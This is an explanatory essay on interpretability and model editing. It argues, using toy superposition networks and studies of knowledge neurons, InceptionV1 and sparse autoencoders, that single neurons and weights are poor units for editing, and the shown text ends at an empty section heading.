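# Why single neurons and single weights are poor units for editing neural networks

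## Neurons, weights and what an edit requires

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output using many learned numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good. Editing a network means changing part of it after training so that one behaviour changes and the rest stays the same. A language model is a network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its owner may want to remove a private address from it, update the club it gives for a footballer, or stop it from calling a function that a software library has dropped.

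Such an edit needs to act on a part of the network that carries the behaviour in question and little else. Single neurons and single weights are mostly poor choices, though they are the obvious candidates. Explaining why requires some vocabulary.

### Inside a transformer layer

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token of the text, and a stack of layers adds to that vector step by step. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from one token to another, and an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward layer), which works on each token's vector separately. Without its small additive constants, the MLP is two lines of algebra:

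$$h = f(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

$$y = W_{\text{out}}\,h$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input vector, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are matrices of learned numbers, and $y$ is what the layer adds to the token's vector. The function $f$ is non-linear and acts on each entry separately. A common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

A neuron is one entry of $h$, and a weight is one number in either matrix. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ fixes which inputs make neuron $i$ fire. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$, written $w_i$ below, is the vector that the neuron adds to the output when it does fire, so the whole layer is a sum over its neurons:

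$$y = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + h_3 w_3 + \dots$$

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpret this sum as a memory in which each row is a key that matches some pattern in the text, and each column is a value that makes certain next tokens more likely. In each layer of the 16-layer model they studied, $x$ has 1,024 entries and $h$ has 4,096, so the model has 65,536 neurons. Each neuron has 1,024 incoming and 1,024 outgoing weights, for a total of about 134 million MLP weights. MLP layers hold roughly two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, which is one reason editors look there for weights to change.

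In the same study, a typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the neurons in a layer, so hundreds of columns went into each sum. In at least about 68 percent of the examples, the layer's top prediction for the next token differed from the top prediction of every single neuron in it.

The first line is slightly more complicated in newer models. In the three code-writing models that *Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines, each entry of $h$ is the product of two numbers, only one of which has passed through $f$. The second line is unchanged, so each neuron still writes one column.

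### Features and directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in Korean or, in an image network, a curve bending to the left. Researchers have not agreed on a much more precise definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad because "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". The second, "any property a human would recognise", excludes, for example, a chemical structure that a protein-folding model represents but chemists have not discovered. They use the third, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and admit that it is slightly circular.

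They also treat each feature as a direction in the space of activations $h$, which has one axis per neuron. For a recipe written in Korean, $h$ is the sum of the Korean direction and the recipe direction, each scaled by how strongly that feature is present. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three features. Korean text produces the activations (1, 0), a recipe produces (0, 1), and legal prose produces (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron is polysemantic because it fires for both Korean and legal prose. The layer is also in superposition, which means that it represents more features than it has dimensions. It can only do this by using directions that are not all perpendicular, so the features interfere with one another. If a later layer detects legal prose by measuring how far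 the activations point along (0.7, 0.7), Korean text with no legal content gives a reading of 0.7 instead of zero.

Features can interfere with each other much less in a large layer than in a two-dimensional example. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of almost perpendicular arrows that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so a layer with thousands of neurons has room for a great many features that interfere only slightly. This interference matters little if the features are rarely present together.

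Polysemanticity is something we observe in a neuron, and superposition is one explanation for it. Two features can have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then look polysemantic even though there is no superposition, and an editor could fix the problem by choosing new axes. When three features are in superposition in two dimensions, no choice of axes gives each feature its own.

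Features might line up with neurons because $f$ acts on each entry of $h$ separately. This makes the axes of that space a privileged basis, meaning that a network can benefit from putting features on them. The vector that passes between layers has no privileged basis. One could multiply a model's word vectors by any invertible matrix, undo the multiplication in the weights that follow, and get a model that computes exactly the same thing, so there is no reason for the 300th entry of a word vector to mean anything in particular. (Some papers also call such an entry a neuron, but "hidden-state coordinate" is less ambiguous.) A privileged basis gives features a reason to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Annotators employed by Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, though the patterns may be related. On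 the other side, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues for the claim in its title. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, and many researchers use one because they distrust neurons as units of analysis.

### The hope of repairing a network like software

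Neurons and weights are the visible parts of a network. Each has an index number, and anyone with the model file can change one. Programmers already fix bugs in software by finding the faulty line, changing it, and checking that everything else still works.

*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) applies this routine to neural networks almost step by step. Its tool, Arachne, starts with inputs that an image classifier gets wrong. It scores the weights that feed the output layer by how strongly the error depends on each weight and how much each weight contributes to the output, and keeps those that no other weight beats on both scores. It then searches for new values for these weights, favouring values that fix the failing inputs while keeping a sample of correctly classified inputs correct. On one standard set of images, this reduced the classifier's most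 frequent confusion by 27.5 percent, and the repairs tended to disturb other behaviour less than retraining did.

Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with software faults is imperfect. They leave open whether a trained network contains a "fault" at all, because its misbehaviour emerges rather than being introduced by a programmer at a particular place. *NeuRecover* (2022) raises the related practical concern that if the suspect weights also affect inputs the network classifies correctly, patching them can cause it to misclassify those inputs.

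Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) took this hope furthest in language models, in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They looked in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks, for the neurons behind single facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. For each neuron, they raised the activation in steps from zero to its normal value and added up how much the probability of the right answer responded. They then kept only the high-scoring neurons that recurred across different wordings of the fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, and they called editing these neurons "knowledge surgery". The average is small partly because they adjusted their cut-off until it fell between two and five, so it cannot by itself show that a fact is stored in four neurons.

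### Three tests of a good unit

Call whatever the editor changes the unit. A good one passes three tests:

- Specificity: changing the unit leaves other behaviour alone.
- Coverage: the unit holds all of the target behaviour, not a fraction of it.
- Predictability: the editor can foretell the effect before making the edit.

In the invented layer, a neuron can pass one test and fail another. Switching off its first neuron takes Korean text from (1, 0) to (0, 0), so coverage is complete for Korean. But it also takes legal prose from (0.7, 0.7) to (0, 0.7), which cuts its reading by half, so specificity is poor. For an editor who wanted to remove legal prose, the same neuron would fail both tests. Single weights are no better as units for editing. A weight in $W_{\text{out}}$ multiplies everything that its neuron carries, so changing it affects both Korean and legal prose, and changes only one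 entry of the output.

All of these measurements start with loss. A language model's loss on a text is the average, over its tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, which makes it easier to interpret. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose evenly among 20 tokens.

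To test coverage, researchers usually set the unit to zero (ablation) and measure how much of the target behaviour is lost. When Dai and colleagues zeroed the neurons they had identified for a fact, the probability of the right answer fell by 29 percent on average. Zeroing a similar number of neurons chosen only for being active lowered it by 1.5 percent. The identified neurons clearly matter to the fact, but most of the answer's probability remains without them. A fall of 29 percent need not mean that 29 percent of the fact is stored there, since other neurons may make up for some of the loss. Dai and colleagues also tried to edit the neurons to produce a new answer, which became the model's top prediction in 34 percent of attempts, compared with none when they edited randomly chosen neurons.

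An edit's specificity is measured by how much it damages everything else. Dai and colleagues erased whole relations by zeroing the output columns of 20 neurons. Erasing "place of birth" appears specific, because it roughly doubled the perplexity on birthplace prompts, from 1,450 to 2,996, but raised the perplexity on all other relations only from 120.3 to 121.6.

However, an average can hide severe damage to one ability. If an edit ruins a model's Korean, raising its loss on Korean text by 3, and one in a thousand test tokens is Korean, the average loss rises by 0.003 and perplexity by 0.3 percent, too little to notice. Perplexity also measures fluency more than knowledge or reasoning, so *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) also tests its safety patches on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Llama-3-8B scored 66.0 percent before its patch and 65.9 after.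 Aya-23, whose patch suppressed toxic output much more aggressively, fell from 50.8 to 43.6. A serious test of specificity should therefore measure loss on particular other tasks as well as perplexity on ordinary text.

Predictability gets the least attention of the three, but without it editing is trial and error. To measure it, one writes down a forecast before the edit and compares it with the outcome. Gu and colleagues did something close to this with models that kept writing outdated library calls. They ranked neurons by how much each contributed to the failure, then by how useful each was for correcting it. The top groups had a Jaccard overlap (shared members divided by all distinct members) of only 0.15 to 0.20. Two lists of 100 neurons with that overlap would share 26 to 33. The neurons that contribute most to a failure are evidently a poor guide to which neurons one should change.

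A well-chosen group of neurons can make an edit that no single neuron in the group could. In the same study, when Gu and colleagues chose neurons for their ability to make the fix and solved for all the changes jointly, the share of tasks the models got right at the first attempt rose from 20.1 to 66.7 percent. Side effects on unrelated code were small in the two larger models and bigger in the small one, where the same number of edited neurons is a larger share of the total.

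### Shared hardware and real dependence

Some side effects of an edit are correct and don't count against the unit that was edited. If an editor changes the club that Lionel Messi plays for, the league he plays in should change too, and probably his country of residence. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these consequences ripple effects and treat them as part of a successful edit. In another of their examples, the editor gives the musician Prince an extra sibling. The model should then also include the new sibling when asked about the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson, which is Prince's full name, or of the founder of Paisley Park Records. Prince should still have the same mother, and Tyka Nelson should still be his sister.

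They tested several editing methods this way, counting only edits that had succeeded and questions the model could answer beforehand. Average accuracy ranged from 38 to 66 percent. In many of the failures, the stated fact changed but its consequences did not, which is the reverse of the usual complaint about editing.

The term "ripple effect" has no agreed definition in the literature. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) defines it as a side effect that editing methods aim to remove completely. By that definition, an edit that moved Messi to Miami but left him in the French league would count as a success, which seems wrong.

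So side effects have two causes. One is shared hardware, where unrelated features use the same neurons or weights, and an edit to one damages the other. If a model writes worse Korean after someone corrects Messi's club, the cause is the choice of unit, because writing Korean doesn't depend on knowing where Messi plays. The other cause is real dependence, where another behaviour relies on the knowledge that the editor changed. That behaviour ought to change even if the unit were perfect, so a fair test of specificity counts only the damage from shared hardware.

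Wanted and unwanted effects of an edit are easier to define than to tell apart. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) finds that an edit tends to spread between two facts when their gradients (the directions in which training would push the weights for each fact) are similar. This helps predict where an edit will spread, but facts with similar gradients need not be logically related, so an edit can miss a fact it should change and change one it should not. Cohen and colleagues listed by hand, for each of 54 relations, the other relations that depend on it, and they concede that it is unclear how to do this automatically. Such lists are possible for facts about people and places, but nobody has one for a behaviour like writing legal prose.

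The erasures by Dai and colleagues show how this makes a real result hard to interpret. Erasing "work location" raised the perplexity on all other relations by 10.1 percent, compared with 1.1 percent for "place of birth". The 20 neurons may also have served unrelated facts. But where people work is related to their occupation and citizenship, so part of the rise may be real dependence. Telling the two explanations apart would require breaking the average down by relation. Damage confined to occupation and citizenship would suggest dependence, while damage to the fact that Kuwait is in Asia would point to shared neurons.

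## A toy network that stores more features than it has hidden units

Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on random numbers, each standing for one feature. In the basic set-up, each number is independent of all the others. No feature relies on another, so any side effect of an edit must come from features sharing neurons or weights. This avoids the problem of telling such sharing from real dependence.

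### The network and its data

The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, and $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. With probability $S$, the sparsity, this strength is zero. Otherwise it is a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to pass the $n$ numbers through a smaller number $m$ of hidden units and reconstruct them on the other side:

$$h = Wx$$

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$, written $W_i$, is the direction of feature $i$ in the hidden layer. The second line uses the same matrix turned on its side, so output $i$ measures how far $h$ points along $W_i$, adds a learned constant $b_i$ (the bias), and applies the ReLU. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction:

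$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The experimenters choose an importance $I_i$ for each feature to reflect that some features help a real network's predictions far more than others.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like a sum of two parts:

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

The first part is large when the network leaves features out, and the second is large when the directions of stored features overlap. In this linear version, storing more than $m$ features is never worthwhile, and training keeps the $m$ most important ones no matter how sparse the features are.

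The ReLU can remove interference between features when features are rare, because most inputs then contain one feature or none. If only feature $i$ is present, at full strength, the false reading on output $j$ is $\text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)$. With zero bias, this is zero whenever the two directions are at least 90° apart, so features that point away from each other interfere only when both are present in the same input. A slightly negative bias also removes false readings caused by small positive overlaps, but it weakens the real signals too.

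### From dropping features to packing them

In one demonstration, five features of unequal importance share two hidden units. When the features are dense, training gives the two most important ones a dimension each, at right angles, and drops the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, the network represents four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represents all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so each feature causes false readings of about 0.3 on its neighbours before the bias reduces them.

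Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a small example to show why it matters that features are rare. Two features share a single hidden unit, and each is independently on (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise off (0). The network stores the first as +1 and the second as −1, so $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the two outputs are $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. When at most one feature is on, the outputs match the inputs exactly. When both are on, they cancel and both outputs are zero. This happens with probability $p^2$, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. Dropping one feature and always guessing zero for it would give an error of $p$. Sharing is therefore better whenever $p$ is below one half, and at $p = 0.01$ the error is 0.0002 instead of 0.01.

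To include importance in this calculation, suppose the second feature matters $r$ times as much as the first, with $r$ at most 1. Dropping it then gives a loss of $rp$, and sharing gives a loss of $(1 + r)p^2$. These are equal when $p = r/(1 + r)$, which is one half for equally important features and about 0.09 when the second feature is a tenth as important. The better of these two networks stores the second feature at full length when $p$ is below this value and drops it entirely when $p$ is above it.

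Elhage and colleagues call this jump a phase change and looked for it in trained networks. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, varied the frequency of both features from 100 percent to 1 percent, and trained ten networks at each setting. The second feature was either not stored, stored opposite the first, or stored alone on the hidden unit. The borders between these three outcomes were mostly sharp.

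Other researchers reproduced these diagrams and found that the borders are less universal than they look. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without the bias, and found a fourth outcome. When both features are common and important, they can each end up with a weight of about 0.7, so the network's output mixes them up. He also found that the transition was gradual in one place. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. The shift from dropping features to packing them together seems reliable, but the exact sparsity at which it happens depends on the network.

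### Deleting one of two hidden units

Packed features fall into regular shapes. To describe them, Elhage and colleagues calculate what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each of two opposite features scores ½. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units, the scores cluster at a few fractions, including ⅔. Three features arranged in a plane as an equilateral triangle each score ⅔, because each overlaps the other two by −½, giving $D = 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔$. The paper warns that this geometry may be partly a quirk of the toy network, but the triangle is convenient for trying an edit.

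The arithmetic that follows is our own illustration, not one of the paper's experiments. Give three features these directions in two hidden units, with zero bias:

$$A = (1,\ 0) \qquad B = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right) \qquad C = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

If only $A$ is on, then $h = (1, 0)$. The three outputs are 1, −½ and −½ before the ReLU, and 1, 0 and 0 after it. $B$ and $C$ work the same way, so the network recovers each feature perfectly when it appears alone.

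Now suppose an editor wants to erase $A$ and tries deleting each hidden unit in turn by setting it to zero. The outputs, in the order $A$, $B$, $C$, are:

| Features present | No edit | Hidden unit 1 deleted | Hidden unit 2 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 0, ¾, 0 | 0, ¼, ¼ |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, ¾ | 0, ¼, ¼ |
| A and B | ½, ½, 0 | 0, ¾, 0 | ½, 0, 0 |

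Deleting hidden unit 1 erases $A$ completely but also weakens $B$ and $C$ to three quarters of their strength. Deleting hidden unit 2 leaves $A$ intact but does worse damage to $B$ and $C$, making them indistinguishable in every later layer. They differed only in the sign of their second coordinate, so without it both become (−½, 0), and each produces ¼ on both the $B$ and $C$ outputs.

The last row shows why the side effect is hard to predict. Deleting hidden unit 1 weakens $B$ when $B$ is alone but strengthens it, from ½ to ¾, when $A$ is also present, because the deletion also removes the interference from $A$. An editor who measured the side effect on only one kind of input would predict the wrong sign for the other.

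This example makes hidden units look like better targets for editing than they are, because $A$ happens to lie exactly on an axis. The network's design doesn't make that likely. Its hidden layer is linear, so the hidden units are not neurons in the strict sense, and the axes are not privileged because rotating all the directions together changes no output. After a 45° rotation of the triangle, deleting hidden unit 1 leaves $A$ at half strength, $C$ at 0.93 and $B$ at only 0.07, so an edit aimed at $A$ does most of its damage to $B$.

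An edit can instead remove $A$'s own direction by subtracting from $h$ its component along $A$. In the original triangle, this is the same operation as deleting hidden unit 1. In the rotated triangle, it also leaves $A$ at zero and $B$ and $C$ at ¾. The edit removes $A$ completely but still weakens $B$ and $C$. Each loses the square of its overlap with $A$, here (−½)² = ¼, and that overlap is the same for any choice of axes.

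In the triangle, the squared overlaps of the three features with any direction add up to 1.5, so deleting any direction takes a total of 1.5 off the features' own readings. The editor can choose only how that loss is divided among the features. Removing $A$'s direction takes 1 from $A$ and ¼ from each of the others, while deleting hidden unit 2 takes nothing from $A$ and ¾ from each of the others.

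For larger layers, the total loss is $n/m$ if the directions have equal length and are spread as evenly as Shi and colleagues' lower bound on overlap allows. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, removing one feature's direction would take 1 from the target and 9 from the other features combined, or about 0.0009 each if the loss is even, which is much less than a quarter. Deleting a typical hidden unit would take about 0.001 from every feature, including the target, so the edit would do almost nothing. The serious side effects in a large layer come from features that overlap the target much more than average.

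Which other features an edit damages depends on which features appear together in the data. Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks tended to represent features that never occurred in the same input in opposite directions, and features that always occurred together at right angles if there was room. If real networks do the same, the other features that an edit damages will mostly be absent from texts about the target, and anyone who tests the edit only on those texts will miss the damage.

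The triangle also allows a perfect edit to a single weight. Setting the weight from input $A$ to hidden unit 1 to zero removes $A$ at both the input and the output, since both layers use the same matrix, and leaves $B$ and $C$ unchanged. (In the rotated version it takes two weights.) But this works only because each feature arrives on its own labelled input, whereas a layer in the middle of a language model receives its features already mixed.

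### Adding real neurons

Perhaps features would keep to the axes if the axes meant something. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a second model, which has a ReLU on the hidden layer too:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(Wx)$$

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

The basis is now privileged, and the hidden units are neurons. The network has five neurons and ten features of decreasing importance. Small networks like this are hard to train well, so the researchers trained 1,000 of them at each sparsity level and examined the one with the lowest loss.

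When each feature is present in at least half of the inputs, all five neurons are monosemantic. Deleting one would remove only one feature, so the neuron is a good unit for editing in this case. When features are present in 20 to 50 percent of inputs, the three most important still have their own neurons, while the next three share the remaining two. At 5 to 8 percent, eight features share the five neurons, and every neuron is polysemantic. At 4 percent or less, each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them, so if every feature has its own pair, deleting a neuron affects four features.

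A privileged basis therefore helps only until the features become rare enough. As the paper points out, however, the model has a serious weakness as evidence. Copying inputs to outputs doesn't require a ReLU in the hidden layer, and training avoids the ReLU's nonlinearity wherever possible. For instance, if the hidden layer has its own bias, training makes that bias positive so that the neurons behave linearly.

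The researchers therefore tried a task that does need the ReLU. Inputs now range from −1 to 1, and the network must output the absolute value of each. Computing this cleanly takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values. With 100 features and only 40 neurons, all neurons are monosemantic when the features are dense. A few become slightly polysemantic when each feature is present in 10 percent of inputs, and all are highly polysemantic at 0.1 percent. Between those two frequencies, both kinds exist, and the monosemantic neurons tend to handle the most important features. An editor might then find a neuron suitable for editing a common, useful feature but none for a rare one, such as a private address.

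Many of the mixed neurons have one main feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. Nearly all of their strongest activations come from the main feature, so someone who labels such a neuron by its strongest activations will think it is monosemantic and discover the secondary features only after deleting it.

In an even more misleading pattern, a neuron may take in one feature with weight 2 and a second with weight −½, and pass them on with weights ½ and 2. The first feature at full strength makes the neuron fire at 2, which gives the correct output of 1 for that feature but a false reading of 4 for the second. The second feature at −1 makes the neuron fire at ½, which causes a false reading of only ¼ on the first. During training, the network learns to correct the large error with another neuron that suppresses the second feature's output whenever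 the first feature is positive. Deleting this suppressing neuron would let the false reading of 4 through but leave the first feature's own output unchanged, even though the neuron fires for that feature.

### Sharing by accident

In all these networks, neurons become polysemantic because the layer represents more features than it has neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that this crowding is not the only possible cause. Neurons can also be polysemantic when features are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with individual neurons. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues show that features can end up on the same neuron by chance, even when there are enough neurons for all of them. They call this incidental polysemanticity.

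A variant of the first toy network has at least as many hidden units as features, has no biases, and receives one feature at a time. Its loss also includes an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the hidden activations. This penalty makes the axes privileged, so the hidden units are called neurons even though the hidden layer has no ReLU.

Training begins with small random weights from each feature to every neuron. The reconstruction error pushes a weight up in proportion to its size, while the penalty pushes every weight down by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink until each feature is connected to only one neuron, usually the one with the largest weight at the start.

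Any two features have a $1/m$ chance of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron. If these weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training pushes at least one of them off that neuron. If the signs are opposite, one weight becomes +1 and the other −1, the final ReLU cuts off the false readings, and training does not separate the features. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs of features, and half of the pairs that share a neuron have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about $n^2/4m$. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, an account of the same work, networks with 256 features and 256 to 4,096 neurons fit this formula fairly well. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in the narrowest network and 4 in the widest.

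The result is the same pair of opposite features that appears in a network with more features than hidden units, so deleting the neuron does the same damage however the pair arose.

It is unclear how common this is outside the toy network. One reader objected that features never appear together in the training data, and predicted that the effect would shrink or vanish if they did. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters, but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together. They also acknowledge that L1 penalties are not common in practice. Elhage and colleagues note that the share of polysemantic neurons in the image network InceptionV1 increases with depth. Crowding predicts this, because later layers detect rarer things. But accidents could also explain it if later layers have more features per neuron, since that would raise $n^2/4m$ too.

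The more useful difference between the two accounts is how many neurons a layer would need to avoid polysemanticity. If crowding is the cause, the layer needs about as many neurons as there are features worth storing. Making it somewhat wider isn't enough, because while there are many more features than hidden units, doubling the units just doubles the number of features the toy network stores. If accidents are the cause, even one neuron per feature is far too few. By the formula, a layer with 1,000 features would need about 250,000 neurons to bring the expected number of polysemantic neurons down to one.

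Changing how a network trains should work well against accidental sharing of neurons, but should hurt performance when the sharing comes from crowding. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy networks with an L1 penalty, but the loss went up because the networks had to give up features. The same penalty causes the accidental sharing in the other experiment, so it is doubtful as a general solution. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports a less harmful intervention in a different toy network. Starting training with negative biases made neurons about as monosemantic as the best L1 penalty did, with a comparable loss on the task, so at least some of the sharing in that network was evidently unnecessary.

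Lecomte and colleagues also suggest splitting a polysemantic neuron after training. They would duplicate the neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that the output stays the same, add a little noise to their incoming weights, and train a bit more. If the two features ended up in the same neuron by accident, each copy might come to represent one of them, and an editor could then delete the unwanted feature by itself. In a layer with more features than neurons, other features would probably soon occupy the extra neuron too.

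## What single neurons in trained networks respond to

The toy networks suggest that rare features will share neurons in real ones. To check this, researchers choose a neuron in a trained network and work out what makes it fire. The best-known findings date from 2017 to 2023 and come from networks that are old or small by today's standards, so they are mostly of historical interest, and the most serious challenge to them appeared in 2026.

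### A neuron for cats and cars

In the image classifier InceptionV1, neuron 4e:55 (number 55 in layer 4e) fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The 2017 article *Feature Visualization* discussed this neuron, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used it as its example of a polysemantic neuron.

There are two simple ways to find out what such a neuron responds to. One is to run many photographs through the network and collect those that make the neuron fire most. The other, feature visualisation, starts from noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to make the neuron fire more strongly. Everything in the resulting image raised the neuron's activation, so the image is evidence of what causes the neuron to fire, as well as what correlates with its firing. For 4e:55, feature visualisation produces whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so the neuron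 is not detecting a subtle property that cats and cars share.

Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them sets the strength of 25 connections between features. Editing that weight therefore changes all 25 connections.

InceptionV1 also has a neuron in layer 4c that seems to detect only cars, by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Deleting one neuron might therefore remove cars from layer 4c, but removing them from the next layer would mean interfering with dog detectors. Layer 4c already separates cars from dogs, so the mixing can't happen because the network is unable to distinguish them. Olah and colleagues think the mixing saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

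After thousands of hours of studying InceptionV1, they believed that the typical neuron was understandable, unlike 4e:55. Their best evidence was a family of curve detectors, each of which fires for curves in one orientation. They tested these neurons on artificial curves, and they rotated photographs until one detector stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started. They also worked out from the incoming weights how the neurons detect curves, then set the weights by hand and got neurons that behaved in much the same way. They still conceded that a curve detector might also respond to something else that was rare or that activated it only weakly.

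### Neurons and learned features in a small language model

The results for language models were less encouraging. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers).

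They compared the neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the layer's activations $h$ as

$$h \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots$$

Each $d_i$ is a learned direction, $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training penalises both the approximation error and the total size of the $f_i$, so only a few are active at a time. The dictionary the researchers examined most closely had 4,096 features, eight for every neuron.

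One author then scored neurons and features without knowing which was which. For each one, he looked at text samples from 11 equal intervals between zero and its strongest activation. His score depended on how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text and the tokens that the neuron or feature made more likely. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, and scores above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

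In a larger test, Anthropic's language model Claude wrote an explanation of each neuron or feature from examples, then used the explanation to judge whether that neuron or feature would promote a given token. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An editor who relied on these explanations would therefore have had little idea which words would become less likely after switching off a typical neuron.

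One of the features responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. No single neuron is this specific to Arabic script. When Bricken and colleagues searched the 20 strongest examples for every neuron, they found Arabic script only once. The neuron whose activity best matches the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The feature's direction has sizeable components on 27 neurons, so someone who wanted to remove Arabic would have to adjust many neurons together.

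The comparison has weaknesses. The blinded sample was small, and its only annotator was an author. A layer with 512 neurons for all kinds of web text is also about as crowded as a language model's layer gets, and the dictionary had eight times as many units, so each could be more specific. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* disputes that the gap is large in general. The features also don't fully account for the layer, since replacing the activations with the autoencoder's approximation keeps only 79 percent of the improvement in loss that the MLP layer provides.

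### Searching for a neuron that matches a feature

Researchers can also start with a feature and look for its neuron. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* for more than 100 features in seven open language models from the Pythia family, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Their method, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether a feature is present in the text from the activations of at most $k$ neurons in a layer. If a probe with $k = 1$ works well, a single neuron tracks the feature.

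Testing every possible group of neurons would take far too long. The researchers therefore first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the feature. For small $k$, they could then find the provably best group among these. They tested each probe on new text and measured its precision (the share of its detections that are correct) and its recall (the share of real cases that it detects), which they combined into one score:

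$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 test tokens are French, and a neuron fires on 900 of the French tokens and on 900 non-French tokens. Its recall is 0.9, its precision is 0.5, and its $F_1$ is 0.64. The low precision could mean that the neuron is polysemantic or that it represents something broader, such as Romance languages. Anyone editing the neuron would have to find out which, because the side effects would be quite different.

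Gurnee and colleagues found heavy superposition in the early layers, where single neurons fired on many unrelated phrases and the models represented a given phrase with a small combination of neurons. This can work because the other phrases each neuron responds to are different, so only the target phrase activates the whole combination. They estimated from the sizes of the weights that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses far more superposition than the rest. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed to respond to one broad property of a text, such as being in French or Python code. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, although some features had split into finer ones and many had not changed.

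This fits the toy networks, where the common and important features got their own neurons. It also suggests that an editor would be more likely to find a usable neuron for French than for one particular phrase. But a probe only compares the texts in its own dataset. The language data came from the proceedings of the European Parliament, which rarely contain chemical formulas, so a neuron that perfectly separated French from other languages there could also fire for chemical formulas without the probe detecting it. The researchers therefore examined their most promising neurons on larger collections of text, but still thought that no available method could prove a neuron monosemantic.

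### Why a neuron's strongest examples mislead

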